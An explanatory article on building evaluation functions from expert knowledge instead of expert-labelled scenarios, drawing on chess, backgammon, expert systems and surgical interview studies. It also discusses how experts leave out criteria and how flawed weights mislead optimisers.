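# Evaluation functions built from expert knowledge as a substitute for expert-labelled scenarios

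## What an evaluation function does and how it replaces expert labels

An evaluation function is a rule that takes a description of a scenario and returns a score. The scenario can be anything an automated system has to judge, such as a chess position, a treatment plan or an answer from a chatbot. The system scores the scenarios it could bring about and uses the scores to choose between them. Chess programs have worked like this since about 1950. Many planners for self-driving cars also generate candidate trajectories, score each one for things like comfort and safety, and follow the best.

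Someone has to decide what raises an evaluation function's score. In many fields only experts can tell a good scenario from a bad one, and their time is scarce. If they help write the function, a machine can use it to score scenarios that no expert has seen. The machine will also act on scores that the experts would have disagreed with.

### The parts of a decision system

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, designed a chess program while the computers that might run it were still being built. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) divides the program into ten routines, which together contain every part of an automated decision system.

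To choose an action, a program needs a description of the scenario, a set of options, an evaluation function and an optimiser. Shannon described a chess position with 64 numbers, one per square, running from −6 for the black king through 0 for an empty square to +6 for the white king, plus one more number for whose turn it is. Some of the program's routines list the legal moves, which are the options, and another makes a move and produces the resulting position. The evaluation function scores that position, and the optimiser picks the move by searching for the highest score.

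The program can play legal chess without the evaluation function by choosing moves at random. Shannon played a few games against a program using this strategy and generally checkmated it in four or five moves.

For each White move, the optimiser checks Black's replies and keeps the one with the lowest score, assuming Black will find it. It then selects the White move whose lowest score is highest. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave them worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. The same alternation of highest and lowest extends to any number of moves ahead. The procedure is not specific to chess. David Eppstein's UC Irvine lecture notes, *Evaluation Functions* (1997), explain that most of the knowledge about the game goes into the evaluation function.

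### A chess position scored by hand

Shannon gave an example of such a function, which in a more compact notation reads:

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3b + 3n + p − 0.5w + 0.1m + …

Each letter is White's count minus Black's. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. The w term is for weak pawns, which can be doubled (two on one file), backward (left behind by their neighbours) or isolated (no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file). The m term is for mobility, the number of legal moves a side has. Each of these differences is a feature, a measurable property of the scenario that the function uses. The number in front of it is its weight, which sets how much the feature affects the score. The weights 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1 are the piece values that chess beginners learn. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates, and made the king's 200 larger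 than everything else combined so that no other gain could make up for losing the king.

Take a simple endgame. White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on a2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a knight on c6 and pawns on a7, b7, f7, g7 and h6. Kings cancel out, and the rest comes to this:

| Feature | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | 5 | +5.0 |
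| Knights | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3.0 |
| Pawns | 4 | 5 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Isolated pawns | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Legal moves | 22 | 19 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| Score | | | | +0.8 |

The score puts White ahead by a little less than a pawn, which is sensible. If White moves the rook to d3, it commands more open squares, White's count of legal moves rises to 24, and the score becomes +1.0. If the rook goes to d7 instead, it stands deep in Black's half of the board and attacks an undefended pawn, but the count falls to 21 and the score to +0.7. So d3 scores higher, although many players would look at d7 first.

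Two things have gone wrong, and Shannon anticipated both. First, the formula has no term for a rook on the seventh rank, which his appendix lists among the features that a fuller function should include, along with passed pawns, pins and attacks near the king. Second, the formula was applied while an undefended pawn was under attack. Shannon wanted it applied only to quiet positions, after the optimiser had followed captures and threats to their end.

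Mobility is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the experts care about. A strong player cares whether the pieces can do something useful, but the formula counts all legal moves because a program can count them. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson on machine-learning data, gives the example of using subscriptions to a bicycle magazine as a proxy for bicycle ownership, since subscribers probably own a bicycle but might not. A proxy is useful only if it is closely related to what it replaces, and in the endgame above the relationship was weak enough that the formula ranked d3 above d7.

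### From labels to a function

An expert label is an expert's judgement of one scenario, such as a grade, a category, or a choice between two options. Machine learning ordinarily uses labels as training data. In supervised learning, as the textbook chapter *Introduction* describes it, a system studies situations that a knowledgeable supervisor has paired with the correct action, then tries to act correctly in situations outside that set. According to the same chapter, when a system has to interact with the world, it is often impractical to get examples that are both correct and representative of everything the system will meet.

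Shannon considered a "dictionary" that would label every possible chess position with the right move, perhaps supplied by a chess master. He rejected the idea because there are roughly 10^43 positions.

Even much smaller labelling jobs are out of reach for most groups of experts. Labelling 100,000 scenarios at two minutes each would take about 3,333 hours, or 83 weeks for one expert working 40 hours a week with no holidays. If three experts labelled every scenario to show where they disagree, the work would take 10,000 hours. Experts would also have to label each new batch of scenarios.

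An optimiser needs far more labels, because it has to evaluate all the scenarios it considers and rejects as well as the ones that happen. The chess program Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. At two minutes a position, an expert would need about 8,000 working years to label the positions from one second of that search.

Instead of labelling scenarios themselves, experts can help write a function that produces the labels. They say which properties make a scenario good or bad and how much each one matters, and a programmer turns their answers into features and weights. Chess players had already done much of this. Shannon observed that most maxims of good play, such as putting rooks on open files and avoiding isolated pawns, are claims about how to evaluate a position. He added that any such principle probably has counterexamples and holds only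 statistically. *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), a contribution to a London symposium the same year, states that a skilled player's subtle and complex concepts have to be reduced to their simplest form for a computer.

Once the function exists, it can produce any of the usual kinds of label. The score serves as a grade. A cut-off on the score sorts scenarios into categories, and comparing two scores gives a choice between two scenarios. If the label should be the correct action, the optimiser scores every available action and returns the best.

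Suppose five experts spend a full week on the function and then label 1,000 scenarios to test it. That takes about 233 hours, or 7% of the 3,333 hours. A week may be optimistic, and these figures are only illustrative. The experts could label 7,000 scenarios in the same 233 hours, so they might as well label everything unless the job is larger than that, in which case each further scenario takes none of their time.

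Setting weights in an evaluation function requires a different kind of judgement from experts than labelling scenarios does. A label applies to one scenario, so a careless label does damage there. If the labels are used to train a system, the damage can spread, but other labels dilute it. An expert who sets a weight is judging every scenario where its feature varies, most of which the expert has not seen.

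Experts can also label a sample of scenarios and let a statistical procedure fit the weights. The features do not have to come from people either. Stockfish dropped its handwritten evaluation in version 16.1 and now uses only neural networks. Like Shannon's formula, these networks take a position and return a score.

### What the score means

It is hard to say what an evaluation function's score, such as +0.8, measures. In *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions* (1987), Abramson and Korf found that the literature on game programs described the score as an estimate of a position's "worth", "merit", "strength", "quality" or "promise", but was uniformly vague about what those words meant. They proposed defining it as the average result if both sides played at random from that position on. Eppstein writes in notes for UC Irvine that in most programs the score is "just a number". The chess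 engine Stockfish used to report its scores in pawns, but +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent.

Whether the sizes of the gaps between scores matter depends on how the system uses the scores. If it only has to pick the best of several options whose results it knows, a ranking is enough. Doubling all the scores, or stretching the top of the scale and compressing the bottom, doesn't change which option ranks first. The lecture slides *Game playing* show that this still holds when the optimiser looks many moves ahead, if the game involves no chance. Philosophers and economists call scores that give only a ranking "ordinal".

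Add dice and it stops being enough. The system now has to average over outcomes according to their probabilities, and averages depend on the distances between scores. *Game playing* gives an example with two options, each of which leads to one outcome with 90% probability and to another with 10%:

| Scale and option | 90% outcome | 10% outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale, option A | 2 | 3 | 2.1 |
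| Original scale, option B | 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Stretched scale, option A | 20 | 30 | 21 |
| Stretched scale, option B | 1 | 400 | 40.9 |

The four outcomes have the same order on both scales, but the system chooses option A on the original scale and the gamble, option B, on the stretched one. An expert who has only ranked the outcomes has given no reason to prefer either scale, so the ranking doesn't settle whether the system should gamble.

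To settle that, someone has to ask the expert about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam is scored 0 and Cardiff 1. The questioner offers the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and varies the odds until the traveller likes both options equally. If the lottery then gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok scores 0.75. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and changing them cannot reverse a choice between gambles.

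A simpler method than using lotteries is to ask directly how much better one thing is than another. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) gives the example of a doctor weighing job offers in five cities, who scores San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. The differences between these scores are meaningful, so going from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) is a bigger improvement for her than going from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15). Some theorists distrust such numbers because no choice the doctor could make would confirm them. When asked to compare two improvements in this way, the economist Mark Machina said he would ask what the question meant.

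Even if the numbers are sound, they measure how strongly the doctor prefers one city to another, which may not reflect her attitude to risk. She may place a city exactly halfway up her scale and still refuse to swap it for a coin toss between San Francisco and Ann Arbor. A system that has to weigh risks for her also needs her answers about gambles.

### One object, several names

Several fields developed evaluation functions independently and gave them different names. Decision analysts use "value function" when the outcomes are certain, and usually reserve "utility function" for scores that can handle gambles. Engineers often write a cost function, where lower is better, and have the optimiser minimise it. Abramson and Korf note that in path-finding puzzles the evaluation function has an exact purpose, to estimate the cost of the lowest-cost route to the goal. A rubric is a list of weighted,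 written criteria that a person or a language model checks one by one, adding up the results to get a score.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, gives two of the terms stricter meanings. A reward function defines the goal by measuring how good the current state is. A value function estimates how much reward will follow in the long run. *Introduction* explains that a state can bring little reward now and still have a high value because states with high rewards regularly follow it. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, which takes no expertise to write down. Shannon's formula is an estimate of value, since having an extra rook is not the goal of chess but players who have one tend to win. An expert who helps write a reward function has to define the goal, and the machine works out which scenarios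 lead there. An expert who helps write a value function also has to judge where each scenario is likely to lead.

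## Why this is the most direct way to transfer expert judgement, and the most difficult

An expert who helps write an evaluation function has to express a whole way of judging as features and numbers. Engineers can ask for less: they can ask for rules, watch the expert at work, or record the expert's verdicts on scenarios. The machine then has to infer whatever the expert doesn't spell out.

### Five ways to pass on expertise

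An if-then rule states a conclusion and the conditions for it. PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease, worked entirely from such rules. Feigenbaum (1977) gives one in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*. If a patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways and at least a mild diffusion defect (gases pass poorly from the lungs into the blood), and two measures of lung volume are at least 10 points above what doctors would predict, then there is strongly suggestive evidence of emphysema.

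Backgammon programmers have tried several ways of transferring expert judgement. In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski trained a network on a large set of positions labelled with a human expert's evaluations. Tesauro's later program Neurogammon learned from demonstrations in recorded expert games (Tesauro 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*). Hans Berliner wrote an evaluation function by hand for the program BKG.

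In a comparison, the expert judges only which of two scenarios is better. Demonstrations contain comparisons too. A throw of the dice in backgammon allows about 20 legal moves on average, so a player who picks one has in effect preferred it to about 19 others.

| Channel | What the expert supplies | What the machine must infer | When it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | Conditions, and the conclusion or action that follows | Nothing, until rules conflict or none applies | The field is narrow and its cases fall into familiar types |
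| Demonstrations | Examples of the task done well | What the expert was aiming at, and what to do in situations the expert never got into | The skill is easier to show than to describe |
| Labels on single scenarios | A grade, category or correct action for each scenario | Which properties of the scenario led to the label | Experts give such verdicts routinely, and new scenarios will resemble the labelled ones |
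| Comparisons of two scenarios | Which of the two is better | Why it is better, and by how much | Experts can rank scenarios but struggle to grade them |
| Evaluation function | Features, weights and the way they combine | Nothing about what the expert prefers, only which option scores highest | An optimiser will examine far more scenarios than anyone can label, and experts can say what matters |

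Rules and evaluation functions are the only methods that don't require the machine to infer what the expert meant. Rules are easier to write, and they work well when each case calls for only one, but problems arise when several apply and conflict. MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed blood infections and recommended drugs, handled this by attaching to each rule the expert's degree of certainty, a number from 1 to 10, and combining the numbers along each chain of reasoning. The rules therefore had weights, and a score determined which diagnoses the program kept under consideration, so MYCIN already had some features of an evaluation function.

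### The case for directness

In the endgame from the previous section, Shannon's formula scored moving the rook to d3 (+1.0) higher than moving it to d7 (+0.7) because it had no term for a rook on the seventh rank. If an expert says that such a rook is worth an extra half pawn, a programmer can add the term in one line. The move to d7 then scores +1.2, and the program plays it. The same line changes the score of every other position with a rook on the seventh rank, including positions nobody has seen.

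Labels could produce the same change, but less directly. The experts would have to grade many positions with rooks on the seventh rank and many without, and a learning procedure would have to identify the rook as the reason for the difference in grades. It might instead pick out a feature that often accompanies such rooks, like a badly placed enemy king. Nobody would notice the mistake until the program misplayed a position that had one without the other.

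*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, defines a heuristic as a function that encodes domain-specific knowledge. The function therefore contains the knowledge itself, whereas a set of labels is only evidence of it.

Programmers have found it convenient to write expert knowledge directly into an evaluation function. The backgammon program BKG had taken about 30 person-months to reach version 8.0 when Berliner reorganised its evaluation function. Berliner (1979) reports in *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains* that the new form made it very easy to add knowledge, and version 9.7 took about eight more person-months. The program's score on problems from an instruction book for intermediate players rose from 45% to 66%. The new version also won 64% of the points against the old one, in a game where Berliner considered a 60% edge "quite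 extreme". Some of the improvement came from the new form of the function, so these figures don't measure the effect of the added knowledge alone.

People can also read and challenge an evaluation function. The builders of MYCIN valued this in their rules. When an expert disagreed with a diagnosis, a companion program called TEIRESIAS helped the expert trace the reasoning back to the faulty rule, recorded a correction and reran the case. Finding the fault is even simpler with an additive evaluation function, because anyone can look down the list of contributions and see which one tipped the decision. *I Know Therefore I Score* (2022) proposes asking experts to state their knowledge explicitly, to prevent the biases they can unknowingly pass on when they label scenarios.

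The transfer is not perfectly direct, because a programmer has to turn the expert's words into something a computer can count, and an optimiser then has to use the score to choose an action. The method also transfers the experts' mistakes. Tesauro notes that over about 20 years experts in backgammon and Othello substantially revised how they evaluate positions and rejected many beliefs they had once held almost unanimously. If a programmer had written those beliefs into a function, the process would have included no data to contradict them.

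### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

In the 1960s and 1970s, the builders of expert systems, programs that reason with knowledge obtained from specialists, learned how hard that knowledge is to get. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had concluded that a program's performance depended mainly on how much specialist knowledge it had and only secondarily on the power of its reasoning method, so acquiring the knowledge became the bottleneck.

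Some of the difficulty was in the programming. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by Buchanan and Shortliffe, reports that the first version of DENDRAL, a program for working out chemical structures, had the atomic weight of carbon written into its code. Whenever the chemists met a new element or isotope, somebody had to change the code. Keeping the knowledge in separate rules largely solved this problem.

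The experts themselves were harder to deal with. Feigenbaum wrote that much of their knowledge was private because they were unable to share it, not because they were unwilling. An expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". The philosopher Michael Polanyi had called this tacit knowledge. One of his examples was that we can recognise a friend's face among a thousand others but usually cannot say how. An expert who uses a feature without being aware of it will not mention it to the programmer or notice that it is missing when reading the finished function.

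Feigenbaum thought that a patient second person could draw out an expert's unstated knowledge by working through many specific problems with them. An encouraging example is PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease. Its engineers chose 100 cases spanning the range of lung diseases and drew 55 rules from one specialist, none of which appeared in medical textbooks. As they added rules and ran more cases, the specialist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by gaps in the rules and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from them. On 150 new cases, the program agreed with the specialist roughly 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a near miss in severity counted as agreement. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of the engineers'. Researchers have since measured how much experts leave out of their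 accounts without that kind of prompting, and found that it can be a great deal.

Game programmers ran into the same problem when they looked for features. Michael Buro's program Logistello beat the human world champion at Othello 6–0 in 1997. In *From Simple Features to Sophisticated Evaluation Functions*, Buro writes that selecting features is one of the most important and difficult parts of building such a program because it takes both knowledge of the game and programming skill. Utgoff, in *Feature Construction for Game Playing*, calls it "the major developmental bottleneck". As recently as 2025, *Zweistein*, which describes a program for the dice game EinStein würfelt nicht!, noted that designing an evaluation function often takes extensive human knowledge and that no standard method exists.

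A feature that is obvious to a player can be hard to describe to a computer. Forks and pins in chess depend on the basic idea that one piece attacks another, but Buro points out that this idea takes a long description if the program has only the contents of each square. The features that matter most can also be hard to learn from experts' games. Good Othello players know how much a corner is worth, so they rarely lose one without getting something in return. A program that learned only from their games would pick up the finer points of play but could miss the value of a corner.

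### Unlike goods on one scale

Once the experts have named the features, somebody has to combine them. *Designing generalisation evaluation function through human-machine dialogue* (2012) deals with programs that simplify a detailed map for use at a smaller scale. Such a program can check its result against a list of constraints. It can usually measure well how far the map satisfies each one, but combining the measurements into one score remains hard.

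The organisers of the first international competition for automated planners, in 1998, tried to rank the five entrants by a single score that combined how quickly a program found a plan, how long the plan was and how the other programs had done on the same problem. Long and Fox (2003), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, report that the results were counter-intuitive in certain cases, and that the organisers gave up and judged time and plan length separately. The organisers could keep the two measures separate, but a program that has to act needs to know how much extra length is worth accepting to get a plan sooner.

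A rate of exchange may also hold only in ordinary conditions. Berliner's example is that an orange is worth two apples, which could be right on average but badly wrong when there is a glut of oranges and a shortage of apples. A fixed weight has the same weakness, so the expert may have to say how it should change with the situation.

Features can also affect one another's value. Utgoff gives an example in which two features add up to 8 points, but a scenario with both deserves only 7. A programmer can fix this by adding a third feature, "both are present", with a weight of −1, but only if somebody notices the need for it. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and no expert will consider them all.

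In some fields the experts couldn't supply even the basic weights. Epstein (1999) observed in *Game Playing: The Next Moves* that players of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, had not agreed on the relative strength of the pieces. Go had thousands of possible features whose interactions nobody understood well. AlphaGo eventually beat the best Go players with methods that relied much less on human knowledge.

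### Scenarios that no expert has met

Experts learn what matters from scenarios that occur, but an optimiser also considers scenarios that don't. Buro points out that a search through all legal moves evaluates many ridiculous positions that would never come up in a real game. A weight that works well in ordinary positions may be far off in these. If the error makes their scores too high, the optimiser will choose moves that lead to them.

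Berliner describes how sensible advice can go wrong in this way. Suppose a program should minimise suffering, which its function defines as the intensity of pain multiplied by its duration. People understand that the aim is to reduce both. But a program that cannot relieve severe pain, and can change only its duration, may well recommend suicide. This can happen even when the function includes a large bonus for staying alive. If the bonus is 100 points and the prospect is 40 years of pain at intensity 8, living scores 100 − 320 = −220 and dying scores 0. Berliner called this a "suicide construction". The expert did not rule it out because they had never thought of the length of a life as something to adjust.

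Multiplying two quantities that each run from 0 to 50 gives a term that runs from 0 to 2,500, which can outweigh everything else in the function. Berliner found it very difficult to anticipate a term's range in a large domain, especially while the programmers were still changing the function.

Sudden steps in the score cause a different kind of error. Chess players advise keeping the king near a corner until the endgame and then bringing it to the centre. Suppose a programmer defines the endgame as any position with less than a certain amount of material, and gives a king in the corner +0.4 before that point and −0.4 after it. The program can exchange a pair of knights, which would improve the rest of the position by 0.5 but bring the material below the threshold. The score would change by 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the program rejects a good exchange to keep the bonus for its king, even though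 the endgame will come anyway.

Berliner named this the blemish effect and said it used to cause occasional serious errors in BKG. The remedy is to let the king's bonus change gradually as pieces leave the board. The chess advice was sound, and a human pupil would have had no trouble with it. But an optimiser acts on the exact formula, so small errors in a function can lead to large errors in decisions.

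### Are labels more direct?

Some researchers responded to the bottleneck differently, by asking experts for cases instead of principles. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) wrote in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* that experts are better at providing good examples than at formalising their knowledge as rules. If so, labels are in a sense more direct than an evaluation function, because they record the expert's judgement itself. A function records the expert's theory of that judgement, which may be wrong.

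Michalski and Chilausky (1980) compared the two methods on soybean diseases. Rules that a program induced from examples did better at diagnosing a few hundred cases than rules that came from an expert. The result needs some caution because Marion Edwards could not reproduce the published results for the expert's rules from the public data, which turned out to be a different version from the one the experiment used. Bloedorn (1992) passed on Edwards's note about this in *Soybean data explanation*.

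Edwards also found that the expert's rule for one disease, phyllosticta leaf spot, contradicted the induced rule. The expert's rule called for normal or above-normal rainfall, and the induced rule for normal or below-normal. Edwards's two sets of data differed on the same point, so it was unclear whether the expert or the examples were wrong. Still, the conflict was visible because both rules were short enough to read.

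AQ15, a program Michalski and colleagues described in 1986, learned from the records of several hundred patients. Its rules for predicting whether breast cancer would return were correct in 60% to 68% of test cases, depending on how much the researchers had simplified them, while five specialists averaged 64%. The best version of its rules for locating a primary tumour among 22 possible sites was correct in 41% of cases, compared with 42% for four cancer specialists.

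These are good results for learning from examples, but they are weak evidence about expert labels. In the breast cancer data, the label was what had happened to the patient within five years of the operation, and the tumour sites were known too. So AQ15 matched the experts without learning from their judgements. Before any learning could start, people also had to name each patient's attributes, 9 for breast cancer and 17 for tumours, and the researchers described both lists as incomplete.

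Some labels are easier for experts to give than others. Doctors name diseases every day, but few experts are used to giving scores. *I Know Therefore I Score* and the work on map simplification both report that experts can find it difficult to score a single example. Asking experts to compare examples avoids this problem, but each answer gives the machine less information.

Tesauro, who had used both expert labels and recorded expert games, calls building human expertise into an evaluation function "an extraordinarily difficult undertaking", whether the function is written by hand or trained on experts' examples. With either method, the programs' evaluations remained substantially worse than the best players' judgement. Backgammon may be an unfavourable case, since in some other fields a simple formula fitted to an expert's judgements has outperformed the expert.

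Writing the function is plausibly the most difficult channel, but the evidence is mostly testimony from people who have tried it. Long and Fox wanted to measure the effort of writing control rules by hand for planning programs, but found no useful way to quantify it. PUFF took less than 20 person-weeks of engineering and BKG about 38 person-months, which is suggestive, although the programs are very different and the comparison is loose. One difference that seems important is that PUFF diagnosed whichever patients the hospital sent, with no optimiser searching for high-scoring cases, whereas BKG could steer towards positions that its function scored too highly.

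Experts also don't have to supply the whole function. Buro (2000), in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, argues that people excel at discovering the fundamental features of a problem by reasoning about it, and leaves the machine to combine the features and set the weights. *I Know Therefore I Score* asks experts for simpler statements: that the score should rise with a certain attribute, how sensitive it should be to that attribute, what its limits are, and how the scores should be spread. A model then learns a scoring function under those constraints, without labels. Both methods are somewhat less direct, because a learning step comes between the expert and the score. The expert doesn't have to give exact numbers, but still has to know which attributes matter.

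## Getting the criteria out of the experts

The people who build an evaluation function usually begin by interviewing experts about particular cases. They turn the answers into draft features, then try these on new cases and revise them, often several times, before setting the weights.

### Choosing the experts

A function that perfectly reproduces an expert's judgement also reproduces the expert's errors. The builders therefore need to know whose judgement is worth copying, and an expert's confidence is a poor guide. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt as certain as before about each new candidate.

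Kahneman studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often excellent. They worked together for several years to find out when intuition can be trusted. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably go with some outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. People building an evaluation function can check both conditions before the first interview.

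A regular environment can still involve luck, as in poker, where better bets make more money in the long run. Long-range political forecasting lacks this regularity. Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for 15 years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Share prices lack it too, because any public information that could predict a price would already have moved it.

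Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing hands in between, which spread the disease. An evaluation function built from these hunches would have passed any test against that ward's records.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different tasks. Decision researchers had mostly looked at fields like clinical psychology, and cognitive scientists at fields like physics. Shanteau's review of the evidence sorted professions as follows:

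| Experts' record | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

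Experts judge better when what they are judging doesn't change, the task repeats, they get feedback, and the problem can be broken into parts. An evaluation function also has to break a judgement into parts, so the method is often easiest to use in fields with good experts. Most of the professions with a poor record have to predict what people will do. In personnel selection, for example, a function that accurately reproduced the experts' judgement would reproduce poor judgement and apply it to far more applicants than any selector could see.

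Experts are usually good only at certain tasks within their field. Auditors may be skilled at checking accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Builders should therefore consider the task as well as the profession. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) counts intelligence analysis and legal reasoning among the fields where important tasks arguably meet the two conditions, although intelligence analysts and court judges are both on Shanteau's list of poor performers. Some tasks in these fields may well meet the conditions, but each would need its own evidence.

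The best evidence that someone is an expert is a record of results. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise partly as superior, reproducible performance, and see a danger in judging experts by how they reason. Many fields have no such records, so builders have to rely on colleagues' opinions. These opinions can still draw on results, as when firefighters say that a fire would have spread less under a different captain.

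### Cases before principles

Experts often give thin answers when asked what makes a scenario good and how much each factor matters. Klein's research on fire commanders suggests why. The commanders usually thought of only one option, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed likely to work, whereas Klein and two colleagues had expected them to choose between two. An expert who has never compared options has no weights to report, and will probably make some up if pressed.

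Interviewers learn more with cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for finding the cues and considerations behind a judgement. The interviewer discusses a particular case with the expert and asks what they noticed, what they took it to mean, and what would have changed their mind. The interviewer then infers the criteria from the answers, without assuming that the expert can explain the decision correctly.

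Researchers had an early success with nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how. When researchers asked about specific babies, the nurses described a range of cues, some of which were missing from the nursing and medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a programmer working from general medical principles could easily have scored them in the wrong direction. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings.

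The cases can come from the expert's memory or from the interviewer. People tend to remember emergencies, but an evaluation function also has to score routine cases. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, an interview study of anaesthesia care, used prepared scenarios of complex but normal work, based on the researchers' earlier observations. With prepared cases, an interviewer can also show every expert the same case, or change a single detail and ask again.

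Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, notes that problems in backgammon books usually come in pairs, with different correct plays in somewhat similar positions. Such pairs are useful in expert interviews because the reason for the different plays must lie in the few features that differ between the positions.

### How much experts leave out

Some of the best measurements of what experts omit come from studies of surgeons. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined how three surgeons taught cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed the lessons, interviewed the same surgeons using cognitive task analysis, and recruited three more to help establish a reference list of 46 steps. On average, the lessons left out 71% of the 14 items of clinical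 knowledge, 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the 5 decisions. The surgeons explained how to do an action only 13% of the time.

In the interviews, the surgeons described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting. Prompting recovered 11 steps but left 15 missing. The true gap may be larger, since the reference list also came from surgeons and cannot include a step that none of them mentioned. However, a teacher may deliberately skip things that students already know, so the figures for the lessons partly reflect teaching style.

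Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt in the femoral artery. Four described it from memory, five described it with visual aids and surgical instruments, and one was interviewed using cognitive task analysis. The surgeons who worked from memory alone left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The interview produced an account about 70% more complete and accurate than the others, but it involved only one surgeon, so some of the difference may be due to the surgeon rather than the method.

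Both studies suggest that experts are especially likely to leave out decisions. This is a problem for anyone writing an evaluation function, because the function depends on the considerations behind those decisions.

Interviewing several experts fills some of the gaps. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about cricothyrotomy. Each surgeon corrected a write-up of their own interview. The researchers merged the six documents, sent the result back to the surgeons, and extracted a checklist of 17 steps worth 19 points, which the surgeons also reviewed. The checklist turns a performance into a score, so it is a simple evaluation function.

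The researchers then randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to lessons based on the interviews or to the usual lessons. The first group averaged 17.75 out of 19 when performing the operation on a model, and the second averaged 15.14. This shows that the interviews produced something teachable. But the checklist used for scoring came from the same interviews as the first group's teaching materials, and one of the interviewed surgeons taught that group, so the test on the model favoured it. The groups' scores on a written test did not differ significantly.

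*Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, which gives guidance on scoring how well surgeons operate, recommends interviewing experts, a process that takes about three to six months and typically involves more than 15 people. The number can depend on when further interviews stop adding anything new, known as "saturation". The interviewers ask for examples of good and bad performance, common errors and the most critical step. They also ask how the skills required might change, which gives some warning of when the criteria will go out of date.

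### Turning answers into features

In interviews, experts use phrases like "a strong blockade", which a programmer has to turn into something countable. In backgammon, two players race their men around a board, and two or more men on a point block the opponent from landing there. For his program BKG, Hans Berliner took each pattern of up to seven blocked points within 12 spaces of a man and counted the dice rolls that the man could still legally play. The program could then look up how badly any man was blocked. Berliner (1977) reports in *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon* that this measure took a good deal of experimentation.

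Features can overlap, so that the function counts the same thing twice. Suppose a backgammon piece has travelled 18 spaces and has a one-in-three chance of being hit, so the expected loss is 6 spaces. If the function subtracts points for both the expected loss and the chance of being hit, it penalises the same risk twice, unless being hit does some further harm. An interviewer can check for overlap by asking the expert whether the second feature would still matter if the first stayed the same.

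Missing context is harder to deal with. Until the end of 1976, BKG used a single weighted sum for all positions in which the two sides could still hit or block each other. This let Berliner specify how useful a feature was in general, but not in particular circumstances. So he sorted positions into classes and gave each class its own weighted sum.

The program played better, but it now made mistakes at the boundaries between classes. It put off normal moves into the next class if they involved a temporary risk. It was also slow to release trapped enemy men, even when it could have gone on to a superior position in the race for home. Berliner tried adding terms that applied only when a move crossed a boundary. The same position could then get different scores depending on how the program had reached it, and the method was very hard to work with.

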